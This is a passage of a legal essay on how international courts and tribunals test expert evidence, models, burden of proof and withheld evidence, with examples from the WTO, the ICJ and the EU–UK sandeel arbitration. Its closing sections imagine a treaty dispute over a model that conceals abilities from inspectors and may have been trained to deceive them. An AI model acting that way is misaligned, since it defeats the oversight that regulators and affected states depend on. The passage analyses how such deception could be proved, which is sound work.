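In *Australia – Apples* (2010), Australia tried to extend this deference to its own experts' judgements. New Zealand had challenged 16 Australian measures on imported apples, including precautions against fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Australia's risk assessment had relied on expert judgement where data were lacking. Australia argued that a panel should ask only whether scientists could regard such a judgement as falling within a legitimate range. In a submission published by its foreign ministry, MFAT (2010), New Zealand called this an attempt to rewrite the third question, about reasoning.

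New Zealand's objection is sound. Suppose experts put the chance of an imported apple starting an outbreak at one in a thousand, but the evidence is equally compatible with one in a million. Both figures may be scientifically respectable, but the higher one could justify strict precautions and the lower one probably could not. If the panel accepts any figure within the range, the government can choose the one that suits its policy without explaining why.

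Australia lost this argument in the WTO Appellate Body's *Australia* (2010). The evidence must be respectable by the standards of the field, and the government must also show how its experts got from that evidence to their judgement. According to the WTO (2010), New Zealand told members that all 16 measures had been found to violate the rules on risk assessment and scientific evidence. *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* (Lewis, 2011) reports that Australia then ended its ninety-year ban. The Appellate Body had already refused, in *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, to rely on an unexplained "yes" from a panel's own experts, so a panel's advisers must explain their conclusions much as governments must.

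The same ruling limited deference in another way. When the panel considered the less restrictive measures that New Zealand had proposed under Article 5.6, it repeatedly warned itself not to make a fresh assessment, and the Appellate Body called this caution "misplaced". *Australia* (2010), a post on a trade law blog, concludes that a panel can be too deferential. Less deference makes sense here because the complainant proposes the alternative and the importing government may never have assessed it. The panel then has to judge for itself whether the alternative would work, so it needs its experts to do more than say whether someone else's reasoning is coherent.

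### Korea – Radionuclides

The panel in *Korea – Radionuclides* had to make a judgement of this kind. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Korea banned some Japanese fishery products and required extra tests for radioactive substances. Japan argued, among other things, that a less restrictive measure would protect Korean consumers well enough. It did not argue that the restrictions lacked a scientific basis, so the four questions about a government's science did not decide the case.

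The panel mostly agreed with Japan, but in April 2019 the Appellate Body reversed its main findings. Brewster and Fischer, in *Fishy SPS Measures?*, attribute Korea's victory to procedure. Korea had defined the protection it wanted partly as a numerical limit on radiation dose and partly in words, including a commitment to keep contamination as low as reasonably achievable. The Appellate Body held that the panel had accepted this definition but had in effect tested Japan's alternative only against the numerical limit. Experts can estimate the dose consumers would receive, but that estimate does not show whether contamination is as low as a country could reasonably achieve.

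The appeal also covered the panel's selection of experts, according to the WTO's report on it, but is not known to have changed the 2008 test of independence. The Appellate Body did not decide for itself whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough, and it had no power to send the case back to the panel. As in the second *Hormones* dispute, the restrictions therefore stayed in place without a final answer to the question on which the experts had advised.

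## How tribunals test a disputed computer model: the Silala and sandeel cases

In *Pulp Mills* and in the case about the road along the San Juan River, the ICJ avoided choosing between the parties' models. It did not have to choose in 2022 either, when it decided a dispute over the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile, because the two states had come to agree on most of the law. Three years later, an arbitral tribunal in *European Union v. United Kingdom* had to examine a model of the North Sea assumption by assumption. The arbitrators upheld the science, although they doubted one important figure and could not work out the correct one.

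### Two models of the Silala

The Silala rises from springs in Bolivia, roughly 0.5 to 3 km from the Chilean border, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 December 2022* (2022). *Preliminary Reflections on the ICJ Decision* (Sindico, Movilla Pateiro and Eckstein, 2022) reports that Chile and Bolivia disagreed about why channels were dug on the Bolivian side in 1928. Chile said they were meant to protect the water's quality, and Bolivia said they were meant to increase its quantity. All three authors were on Bolivia's legal team.

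When Chile sued in 2016, Bolivia maintained that the customary rules on shared rivers did not cover any flow the channels had added, so the more water they had added, the less Chile could claim. Nobody could measure what the flow would be without the channels, so both sides simulated it.

DHI, a consultancy working for Bolivia, attributed a large increase in the flow to the channels. Chile's experts thought the effect was small. They built their own models and also used DHI's, and reported that both supported Chile. Running an opponent's model is a good test because an expert can change one assumption and see how much the result changes. This is especially useful when the result is a difference between two simulated flows, because if each simulation may be off by 5%, the errors could hide a true difference of 2%.

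Howard Wheater, one of Chile's experts, had addressed the Court in *Pulp Mills* as a member of Argentina's legal team. This time he was not among his client's counsel. In *Written Statement of the Experts of the Republic of Chile* (Wheater and Peach, 2022), he and a colleague signed a separate report that begins with their qualifications. The Court had said in 2010 that it wanted to hear from scientists in this way, as experts rather than as counsel.

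The experts never agreed on how much water the channels added, but the number lost most of its legal importance. At the hearings, Bolivia acknowledged that customary law governed all of the Silala's water, including any the channels had added. Chile accepted that Bolivia could dismantle the channels, and that a resulting loss of flow would not in itself be unlawful. The judges in the ICJ's *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala* (2022) therefore found that four of Chile's five claims and two of Bolivia's three counter-claims no longer had any object. They rejected the remaining claim and counter-claim for reasons that did not depend on which model was right. Chile had not shown that Bolivia's works carried a risk of significant harm, and Bolivia's counter-claim was hypothetical.

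The experts may still have influenced the outcome. A state has a reason to drop a claim when its evidence is unlikely to convince the judges, although Bolivia may simply have reconsidered its legal position. Movilla, who was part of Bolivia's team, sees the case as helping to work out how the parties' experts should take part in technical disputes. She also examines what the Court may have overlooked by treating so many claims as settled.

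### A fishing ban and a model of the North Sea

Sandeel are small, eel-like fish that seabirds, marine mammals and larger fish eat. In March 2024 the United Kingdom banned fishing for them in the English waters of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters. EU vessels, particularly Danish ones, had held almost all the quota, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty*. The EU brought a claim under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the treaty that has governed its relations with the UK since Brexit. Each side may regulate fishing in its own waters under the treaty, but must base its measures on the "best available scientific advice" and have regard to the principle that those measures should be proportionate and non-discriminatory.

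The three arbitrators held a three-day hearing in January 2025 and decided the case on 28 April, only six months after the EU had requested arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) mentions no expert appointed by the tribunal and no cross-examination. A Danish professor attended with the EU's delegation, but the arbitrators cite only the two sides' lawyers and agents when they refer to the hearing in their analysis of the model.

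For the English ban, three British advisory bodies (Natural England, Cefas and the JNCC) had reviewed the scientific literature and used a model called Ecopath with Ecosim. The model divides the animals of the North Sea into groups, such as sandeel and seabirds, and represents which groups eat which. Modellers can change the amount of fishing in the model and see how the biomass, or total weight, of each group responds over the years.

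The advisers simulated several levels of sandeel depletion, from none to 50%. The current level was about 20%. To decide which simulation matched a ban in UK waters, they calculated what share of the North Sea catch came from those waters, and got an average of 58% for 2003 to 2020. Assuming for simplicity that depletion falls in proportion to the catch, a ban that removes 58% of the catch would cut depletion from 20% to about 8%. If UK waters supplied only 39%, depletion would fall to about 12%, and the birds would gain less.

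Using the 58% share, the advisers predicted that a ban would raise seabird biomass by 7% in around ten years. Uncertainty in the model's own settings gave a range of 6% to 8%.

### Four attributes and two lines of attack

The UK wanted the tribunal to follow *Whaling*, in which the ICJ had declined to define scientific research. The arbitrators thought they needed more precision. They held that scientific advice must be objective, evidence-based, methodologically rigorous within a scientific discipline, and transparent, meaning open to scrutiny and corroboration. They did not require peer review, and even the EU accepted that advice could be scientific without it.

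The sandeel tribunal read "best available" as a comparison with other advice, including advice that a government could reasonably have obtained when it made its decision. A government cannot defend weak advice merely by pointing out that nobody had written anything better, but it does not have to wait for ideal advice before acting.

This left the EU with two ways to attack the British advice. It could produce better advice, or more compelling evidence that would have led to better advice, or it could show that the British advice was deeply flawed in itself. The tribunal rejected the UK's argument that a complainant must always bring its own scientific evidence, and added that the EU did not have to build and run a rival ecosystem model. This was important because few challengers could build one in time. But a challenger that relies only on flaws in the advice must show that they are very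 clear and that the advice is "irredeemably flawed".

Both sides also accepted that flaws count only if, taken together, they would make a material difference to the results. The tribunal had to decide whether the advice met the standard and whether the ban had a rational or objective relationship to the advice. Both sides agreed that it should not settle scientific controversies or make scientific judgements of its own.

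### What the model's "Key Run" status was worth

Earlier versions of the model had passed two reviews. The scientists Mackinson and Daskalov developed the original over six years and published it in 2007 after peer review. In 2015 a working group of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body that advises on fisheries, reviewed a version with data from 1991 to 2013. The group granted it "Key Run" status, which meant it accepted the model's settings and output as a quality-assured source for ICES advice. The British advisers then added data up to 2020.

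The parties disagreed about whether the model kept its status after this update. The working group had wanted a model it could update every few years with readily available data, which supported the UK's position. But the group normally carried out a new Key Run every three years, or when it had enough new data, which suggested that the approval was meant to expire. According to the ruling published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the updated model was not the one ICES had approved, and nothing in the record suggested that the status would carry over automatically.

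The approval still helped the UK indirectly. When the EU complained that the model lacked certain details, the arbitrators noted that the 2015 version had lacked them too. The EU had a good answer, which was that ICES had not approved the model for predicting the effects of closing part of the sea. Leaving out those details might be harmless in the uses ICES had approved but serious in this one.

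The advisers calculated the 58% figure outside the model and used it to choose between the model's results, so even a new review of the model might not have covered the number that caused the most trouble.

### Is the share 58% or 39%?

The EU first objected to the years behind the 58% figure, because in 2011 ICES had changed how it managed the fishery. The UK replied that using only 2011 to 2020 made no material difference. At the hearing, the EU raised a better objection. The advisers had divided the EU and UK catch from UK waters by the total EU and UK catch, leaving out Norway's. The EU said that with Norway's catch included, the share for 2011 to 2020 was 39%.

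The UK answered that no public data showed where Norwegian vessels had caught their sandeel. It said the EU must have reached 39% by assuming that these vessels caught none in UK waters. When the UK tried the same method, it got 41%.

The effect of leaving out Norway's catch depends on where Norway caught it. Suppose EU and UK vessels catch 100 tonnes, 58 of them in UK waters. If those 58 tonnes are 39% of the whole catch, the total is about 149 tonnes and Norway caught about 49. If Norway caught all its fish elsewhere, the share caught in UK waters is 39%. If it caught half of them in UK waters, the share is 55%, and if it caught all of them there, 72%. Leaving Norway out exaggerates the share only if less than 58% of its catch came from UK waters.

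The tribunal could not tell how the EU had reached 39% or how the UK had reached 41%. The EU cited a table that listed catches by country but not by location. Another ICES table listed them by management area but not by country. The arbitrators did not understand why the advisers had not used such data to take Norway's catch into account, and said the omission raised questions about methodological rigour.

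The tribunal then looked at the advisers' own results, which covered a lower share of 38% and an upper share of 73% as well as the average of 58%. The lower share is almost the same as the EU's figure, and using it reduced the predicted increase in seabirds from 7% to 4%. In the model, most fish species and marine mammals also gained less, but the ban still helped seabirds. The tribunal concluded that the prediction was likely an overestimate, but that the EU had not shown a flaw serious enough to disqualify the advice.

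Before the final ruling, the UK asked the tribunal to write that the figure "may have been" an overestimate. It questioned how the arbitrators could call an overestimate likely when they could not assess the EU's alternative. They kept the word "likely" and said that it expressed their view cautiously. The UK's objection has some force, because the tribunal did not identify evidence that Norwegian vessels fished mostly outside UK waters, though this may well be true.

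### Flaws in the food web

The EU's other criticisms concerned the model itself. It said the most important flaw was probably how the model handled location. The model spreads predators and sandeel evenly across the North Sea, but a nesting bird can feed only within a certain distance of its colony, so closing waters farther away might do it little good. The advisers had acknowledged that this simplification could make the model overestimate or underestimate some effects of fishing.

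The EU argued that the UK could have used Ecospace, an extension that adds a map to the model. Ecospace had been available since 2013, and Cefas, one of the three advisory bodies, had helped write a paper on ecosystem modelling that mentioned it. The UK replied that Ecospace was a general tool that modellers would first have to adapt to the North Sea. They would need data on habitats, temperature, fishing costs and how animals move, and would then have to rebuild and retest the model.

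The EU lost this point because it did not show that the necessary data existed for the North Sea. The tribunal said that it was not penalising the EU for failing to bring an expert or a rival model. But an expert who had built such a map could have explained what data it required and how long the work would take. The rule that a complainant needs no scientific evidence of its own is therefore of limited use to one arguing that something better was feasible.

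A similar problem arose because the model treated sandeel of all ages as a single group. The EU pointed out that kittiwakes feed their chicks on young sandeel, which the fishery does not target, so a ban might help them less than the model implied. The advisers had admitted that the model might overestimate the effects of fishing for this reason. Other evidence suggested that many seabirds eat both adult and juvenile sandeel, switching from adults to juveniles as the breeding season goes on. The UK said that dividing sandeel by age would be an "immense undertaking". The tribunal held that the data did not exist in a form the advisers could reasonably have used. It was also unclear whether dividing sandeel by age would have made a material difference.

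The criticism about seabirds was easier to assess. The model already calculated separate results for diving and surface-feeding birds, but the advisers had added them together. The tribunal found this hard to understand, since separate results might have helped the minister. But the total would have been the same, so combining the results did not disqualify the advice.

The EU also objected that the simulations assumed constant fishing pressure until 2100, although ICES reduces fishing when stocks are low. The UK described this as a standard convention for comparing a future with fishing to one without it. The EU did not develop the point, and the tribunal said it lacked the evidence to assess it.

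The arbitrators said that one can always find flaws in ecosystem models, and that rejecting the advice because of them would "denigrate the potential" of such models to complement other evidence. They held that the alleged flaws did not disqualify the advice "either individually or collectively". The model was also only part of the advice. The EU did not challenge the advisers' literature review, or a separate response in which ICES said that national rules had to protect local food supplies for predators. The Scottish government had relied on a scientific review that contained no modelling of its own, and the EU accepted that this review was the best available advice.

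### Why the UK lost over English waters

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025) reports that the tribunal unanimously dismissed the EU's claim about scientific advice. The tribunal also found the sandeel fishing ban non-discriminatory and upheld it in Scottish waters, but held that the UK had failed to have regard to the principle of proportionality when it closed English waters.

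The reason concerned access to fishing waters and had little to do with the model. After Brexit, the two sides had agreed to give each other's vessels full access to their waters during an adjustment period ending on 30 June 2026. Either side could still take conservation measures, but the tribunal held that it had to weigh the other's right of access first. The main document behind the English decision considered the cost to EU vessels, but it mentioned access only to assert that the ban would not breach the treaty. It also did not explain why the ban was too urgent to wait until the period ended.

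The Scottish papers did mention the adjustment period, and they cited the deaths of many seabirds from avian flu in 2022 as a reason for urgency. The estimated cost was also much smaller. EU vessels stood to lose a catch worth between £3.1 million and £4.0 million a year in Scottish waters, while officials assessing the English closure valued those vessels' sandeel landings at £41.2 million a year.

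The overestimate came up again at this stage. In February 2023, an impact assessment forecast that seabirds would increase by 4% to 8%. The September recommendation to the minister cited 7% and appeared to rely on it, although it acknowledged that such forecasts were uncertain. In its ruling, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal found that an overestimate alone did not mean that the UK had ignored proportionality. It said that a serious error that might alter the balance of costs and benefits would need careful assessment, but it did not ask whether a benefit of 4% would have altered the balance here.

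Like Japan after *Whaling*, the UK tried again, announcing on 25 June 2025 that the English ban would stay. Wolters Kluwer quotes the UK as saying that a new decision, based on updated advice and evidence, had resolved the failings the tribunal had identified.

### Is the materiality test too forgiving?

Some test of this kind is necessary because every ecosystem model simplifies, and governments could not rely on models at all if any error were enough to reject one. The test also works well when a tribunal can replace the disputed figure with the critic's and see how the result changes. The arbitrators did almost exactly this with the 38% share. They did not need to know the true share to see that the model would still predict more seabirds if the EU was right. The ICJ had reasoned in a similar way about the sediment from the road along the San Juan River.

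But the tested range did not allow for the error that the EU had identified, because the advisers took the range from the same EU and UK landings, without Norway's. The EU argued that correcting the average would move the whole range. The UK replied that the range stayed where it was and that 39% fell inside it. If the omission affected every year about equally, the EU was right about the arithmetic. The correction that lowers 58% to 39% would also lower the bottom of the range from 38% to about 26%, and the smallest predicted increase in seabirds would fall from 4% to roughly 3%. The ban would still help, but 4% would become the central estimate instead of the low one.

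Whether that is material depends on what the government used the model for. The UK said the purpose was to explore broad trends, and the trend remains. The EU replied that the advisers had set out to quantify the effects of a closure, and the minister had received a specific number. A fall from 7% to 4% removes more than 40% of the predicted benefit. The tribunal never said how large an error would have to be to be material.

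The tribunal also examined the flaws almost entirely one at a time. According to the EU, several of them raised the predicted benefit, and errors in the same direction compound. If correcting either of two flaws alone would cut the predicted benefit by 40%, correcting both would cut it by 64%, from 7% to about 2.5%. The tribunal's finding that the flaws did not matter collectively is one sentence long and includes no such calculation, though nobody had given the tribunal the numbers to make one.

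The tribunal treated the decision to add the two groups of seabirds together as immaterial because it made no difference to the total. But the EU had proposed a smaller closure instead, around the feeding grounds of breeding birds such as kittiwakes, which feed at the surface. A minister choosing between a full and a partial closure could have found the result for surface-feeding birds more useful than the total.

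The test is too forgiving when a tribunal treats a flaw it cannot assess like one it has found harmless. The arbitrators had good grounds to think that the ban would still benefit seabirds with a 39% share. But they did not know how far a better model of the sandeel's age or the birds' location would have changed the result. The EU lost on those points because, as the complainant, it had to prove its case. That may be a fair way to decide who wins, but it is little guide to the model's quality.

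The tribunal probably reached the right overall result on the science. The unchallenged literature gave the UK reasons to protect sandeel even without the simulations, and the Scottish ban shows that a government could defend a closure without modelling of its own. The tribunal said it did not need to decide whether the English advice would have been good enough without the model. Deciding that question would have given the UK's victory a firmer basis than a calculation the arbitrators could not follow.

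The tribunal sent the parties two sets of written questions, and it could also have required each side to file the calculation behind its percentage, with every catch figure and its source. An independent fisheries scientist could probably have checked both calculations quickly. Rebuilding the model with a map would have taken far longer, and the treaty gave the tribunal only 100 days to produce an interim report, a deadline it missed by about a month.

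## Burden of proof, standard of proof and evidence held by one side

In the sandeel case, the EU lost several points because the data to settle them was missing and the EU, as complainant, bore the burden of proof. The standard of proof determines how convinced the judges must be before they treat a fact as established. Both rules disadvantage a claimant whose opponent holds the evidence, as State B would if it refused to let anyone examine its company's model.

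### Who has to prove what

At the ICJ, the party that asserts a fact must prove it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that the river treaty took a precautionary approach, under which governments guard against serious harm before scientists are certain of it, and that this shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay. The Court said in 2010 that such an approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but that it did not reverse the burden of proof. It added that Uruguay should still cooperate by providing any relevant evidence it had.

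In the Congo compensation case, the Court accepted that it could apply the rule flexibly where the respondent was better placed to establish a fact. Because Uganda had occupied Ituri, it had to show that a particular injury there did not result from its failures as the occupying power.

WTO panels also require the party that makes a claim or raises a defence to prove it, but the burden can shift during the case. The Appellate Body explained this in *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), after India had challenged an American limit on its exports of those garments. Once a party has made a prima facie case, the other side loses unless it rebuts the resulting presumption. The amount of evidence needed to make a prima facie case varies from case to case. The Appellate Body rejected India's argument that the United States should have to justify the limit from the outset. India still won the dispute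 because, according to the WTO, the panel had found that the limit violated two articles of the agreement on textiles.

The two systems may differ less than they seem, since a respondent at the ICJ that leaves good evidence unanswered is also likely to lose. The WTO rule makes this explicit but does not specify how strong the first showing must be. Barcelo (2008), in *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement*, calls the Appellate Body's terms "disturbingly ambiguous" and warns that a future panel might demand overwhelming proof at this stage. A positive result from State A's probe might oblige B to explain itself if modest evidence is enough to raise a presumption, but A would need much more if the evidence must be strong enough to win the case unanswered. The sandeel tribunal did not decide whether the burden can shift this way under the EU–UK treaty.

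### From "fully conclusive" to more likely than not

In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Bosnia accused Serbia before the ICJ of responsibility for genocide during the Bosnian war. Bosnia argued that because the case concerned a breach of treaty, it only had to show that its allegations were more likely true than not. Serbia argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court held that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence, both that genocide took place and that it was attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent and punish it.

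Greenwood built on this ruling in *Pulp Mills*. He reasoned that if allegations as grave as genocide call for a high level of certainty, a lower level must be acceptable for less grave ones, and that polluting a shared river is serious but not of the same character. He also thought the higher standard would make it "all but impossible" for a state to prove an environmental claim. In his view, Argentina only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely true than not. The majority named no standard, but it may have applied a higher one, since it found "no conclusive evidence" of harm.

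The standard of proof also affects how much the burden matters. Suppose judges expressed their belief in a claimant's case as a percentage, which they never do. If a party only has to show that its version is more likely than not, moving the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the standard is 95%, whichever side has the burden loses when the judges' belief is anywhere between 5% and 95%, so a claimant could lose at 94% and a respondent at 6%. The refusal to reverse the burden therefore did Argentina little harm under Greenwood's standard, but could have done it a great deal under a stricter one.

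Either standard of proof could apply to a breach of an AI treaty, depending on the accusation. If A claims that B let a company deploy a model without adequate checks, the case resembles *Pulp Mills*, where the treaty required due diligence from a state regulating a private mill. Greenwood's worry about impossible proof would apply even more strongly, since analysts cannot reliably agree about the circuits of even a small model. If A claims that B's government had the model trained to deceive inspectors, it is alleging bad faith, and the judges would probably want nearly conclusive evidence. A would do better to bring the claim about inadequate checks unless it had documents or witnesses to prove that B's government planned the deception.

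If the judges begin at even odds, two independent three-to-one findings in A's favour raise the probability of A's claim to 90%. This easily satisfies Greenwood's standard, but A would need a third such finding to pass 95%. If the judges begin at odds of one to nine because they think few models conceal abilities, the same two findings only bring them to even odds.

### Who knew about the mines?

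*Corfu Channel* shows how a state can prove what another government knew without access to its records. On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between Corfu and the mainland. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and *Volage* struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 people and injured 42, according to the ICJ's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same area. The Court later declared that this sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

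Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines but offered hardly any evidence, and Albania said it had no navy. Britain argued harder that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen crews load mines onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik, and that the ships left around 18 October. The judges sent two experts to Sibenik to check his account. They did not decide whether he was truthful, because what he had seen himself could not prove, with the certainty such a grave charge required, that those ships had mined the channel.

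Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. In the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the Court said that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knows of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But this control often prevents the injured state from obtaining direct proof, so that state may have "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The standard of proof remained high, since the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

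Some of the evidence came from Albania's own conduct. Albania had watched the channel closely. Its coastal guns had fired at two British cruisers in May 1946, and just before the explosions its lookouts had orders to report every movement in the strait. After Britain swept the channel for mines, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but did not protest that someone had mined its waters. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not. The judges thought this behaviour made sense if Albania knew about the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

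The rest came from the Court's experts, naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. They estimated that the minelayers would have spent between two and two and a half hours in the area, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the coast. The judges did not find the experts' first report entirely conclusive, so they sent them to the scene, though the Norwegian was too ill to go. On the moonless night of 28 January 1949, the other two tested whether lookouts at St George's Monastery would have noticed a ship. They used an unlit motor vessel, 27 metres long and low in the water, with no bridge or funnel. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and sighted it at 570 metres, and it stayed visible up to about 1,900 metres. Experts from both sides and Albanian officials were present.

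The experts called it "indisputable" that coastguards keeping a normal lookout with binoculars at three named points, in normal weather, must have noticed the minelaying. Albania itself had said that it kept lookouts at two of these points. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, reasoning that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. A lookout had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left time to warn them.

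Judge Zoričić, who dissented, pointed out that the experts' conclusion depended on conditions nobody had proved. The Court did not know the date of the minelaying or the weather that night. Nobody had proved there was a post at Denta Point, the only one of the three from which lookouts would necessarily have seen ships laying mines. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, just beyond the distances in the test. Lookouts there could have seen ships pass without realising what they were doing. He also thought the behaviour of a new and inexperienced government was poor evidence of what it knew.

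His objections show that the experts' test alone could not support the result. The test is more persuasive together with Albania's silence about the mines, because a government that guarded the strait so closely would have had good reason to protest if the minefield had surprised it. The judges also left Albania room to answer, saying that a state in its position may have to explain, up to a point, what it did to find out what happened. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, concludes that the freer use of indirect evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof. It came close to doing so here, since only Albania could have supplied the lookouts' records or explained its silence.

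### Documents that states kept secret

In the same case, Britain withheld naval orders called XCU, which might have shown whether its ships had instructions to spy on Albania's coastal defences. A British commander's report mentioned the orders, and the ICJ asked for them under Article 49 of its Statute. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The judges said they could not draw conclusions from this refusal that differed from those the actual events supported, and held that the ships' passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

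In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice declined to ask Serbia for the full records of its Supreme Defence Council. Serbia had filed the records with passages blacked out, explaining that the council had classified them as a military secret and that ministers had classified them on grounds of national security. Bosnia asked the Court to order disclosure because the full text might show how far Belgrade directed the Bosnian Serb forces. It also argued that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof on this issue. The Court denied both of Bosnia's requests for the unedited records, observing that Bosnia had extensive other evidence, especially from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It wrote that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions.

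That Bosnia had a lot of other evidence was a weak reason not to require the unedited records, because it does not show that this evidence covered what Serbia had blacked out. The ruling was especially hard on Bosnia because the Court also required fully conclusive proof of Serbia's responsibility. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh argued in his dissenting opinion that the Court should have required the unedited records or, failing that, allowed freer inferences, as it had in *Corfu Channel*. IWPR, a conflict-journalism organisation, reported in *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007) that some analysts thought the missing records had seriously affected the outcome. Nobody outside the small group with access to the records could know whether they would have helped Bosnia.

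The WTO's Appellate Body has been clearer about adverse inferences, the conclusions judges draw against a party for withholding evidence it controls. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil complained that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada how a state agency had financed one airline's purchase. Canada did not provide the details, partly out of concern for business confidentiality, and argued that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case. The Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer such requests, and that a panel may ask before either side has made its case. It described drawing inferences, including from a refusal to answer, as an ordinary part of finding facts.

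But the panel in *Canada – Aircraft* had not drawn the inference that Brazil wanted. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it could not find that the panel had abused its discretion. It let the panel's decision stand and left Brazil free to bring another complaint. The case is therefore good authority that panels may draw such inferences, though they seldom do. One exception is *Turkey – Rice* (2007), where Turkey repeatedly failed to answer the panel's requests and the panel was willing to infer facts that the United States would otherwise have had to prove. In the first *Hormones* case, by contrast, the United States and Canada kept their information on one hormone confidential and still won.

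### Seven advantages of the side that holds the model

Domestic courts have already faced similar refusals over software. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied disputes over AI and older automated systems, mostly in the United States. They found that claimants often have to justify a request for access with evidence they could get only through that access. Defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order its disclosure in 21. When a judge did order disclosure of a similar program's code, an audit found an undocumented design choice that exaggerated the likelihood of guilt.

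Cen and colleagues list seven things that a developer usually has and a claimant lacks. The table applies them to State A's case.

| Access to | What State A could do with it |
|---|---|
| The model | Question it at length, read its activations and run interventions |
| Training data | Check whether the company trained it on examples of evasive answers |
| Documentation | Learn what the company knew about the model's abilities, and when |
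| Logs of use | See whether it gave customers help that it told inspectors it could not give |
| Expertise | Choose the right tests and answer B's experts |
| Computing power | Repeat an analysis often enough to show that the result is stable |
| Infrastructure | Use tools that would take a long time to build |

They also argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A claimant with limited access to a model may partly make up for it with better documentation and enough computing power to test the model systematically. If logs showed that the model found the flaw in a power-grid program for a customer in March and told inspectors in April that the same program was fine, A would hardly need the activations. *AuditBench* gives this argument some support, since its most successful tool did not look inside the models.

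Substitution fails if the model hides the ability from everyone, because its logs would then match those of a model without the ability. Cen and colleagues recognise more generally that several explanations can fit the same outputs, even when only some of those explanations would make the developer liable.

For disputes about access, the study proposes a test in three steps. The judge first asks whether the claimant could prove its case without more access, and whether it could prove it with everything the developer has. The request goes forward only if the answers are no and yes. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the facts behind its claim:

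benefit of the request / risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline / risk of the baseline

Suppose questioning the model is the baseline, with a benefit of 6 to the claimant and a risk of 2 to the developer, a ratio of 3. A copy of the weights might have a benefit of 12 and a risk of 24. Its ratio of 0.5 is below the baseline, so it fails. An examination by neutral experts on the developer's machines might have a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2.5. Its ratio of 4 is above the baseline, so it passes. In the last step, the developer may offer an alternative that is just as useful to the claimant, or accept an adverse inference instead of granting access.

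The test organises the argument sensibly, but B would know far more than the judges about the risks and would have a reason to exaggerate them. A could also lose at the first step if B persuades the judges that evidence from inside models is too unreliable to prove concealment. A would then get no access under the test, and could not prove its case even with full access. A national court can punish a company for disobeying an order, but the International Court of Justice can ask for evidence and formally note a refusal, which leaves adverse inference as its main response.

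### What a refusal can prove

A refusal is evidence only to the extent that a state with something to hide is more likely to refuse than one without. Suppose that 90% of states whose models conceal abilities would refuse to hand over the weights, and that 60% of states with honest models would also refuse, to protect the weights from theft. The refusal then favours A by only 1.5 to one (90/60), so judges who started at even odds would put the probability of concealment at 60%. Suppose instead that A asks for a sealed examination by neutral experts on the company's premises, which 90% of states with concealing models would still reject but only 10% of states with honest models would. A refusal then favours A by nine to one. A narrow and well-protected request is therefore more likely to succeed, and makes a refusal more damaging.

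This reasoning assumes that B knows what an examination would find. Serbia knew what was under the black ink, and Canada knew how its agency had financed the aircraft. B's government may not know whether the model conceals anything, and the company may not know either. If B would refuse an examination whether or not the model concealed anything, its refusal is not evidence about the model. The refusal may still be evidence about B's diligence, because a government that has never examined a model or required anyone else to do so cannot easily claim to have supervised it. *Corfu Channel* supports asking B what it did to find out whether the model conceals anything.

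Judges could also adapt the experts' visibility test by giving neutral evaluators the same access that B's regulator had, along with a set of models with planted abilities, and counting how many of those abilities they detect. If the evaluators found nearly all of them, it would be harder for B to say that nobody could have known. B could reply, much as Zoričić did, that the evaluators were looking for something and the regulator might not have been. That reply would help B against a claim that it knew, but not against a claim that it should have looked.

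A plea of national security would probably fare better than one of trade secrecy. In *Canada – Aircraft*, the Appellate Body did not accept business confidentiality as an excuse for withholding information, and a court can reduce the risk of disclosure by limiting who sees the evidence and where. But when states raised national security, the ICJ drew no inference from Britain's refusal and declined to order Serbia to produce its records. The main WTO agreement on trade in goods also allows a member to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. B could make such a plea in good faith, because anyone who obtained the weights of a model that finds flaws in power grids could use the model to attack those grids.

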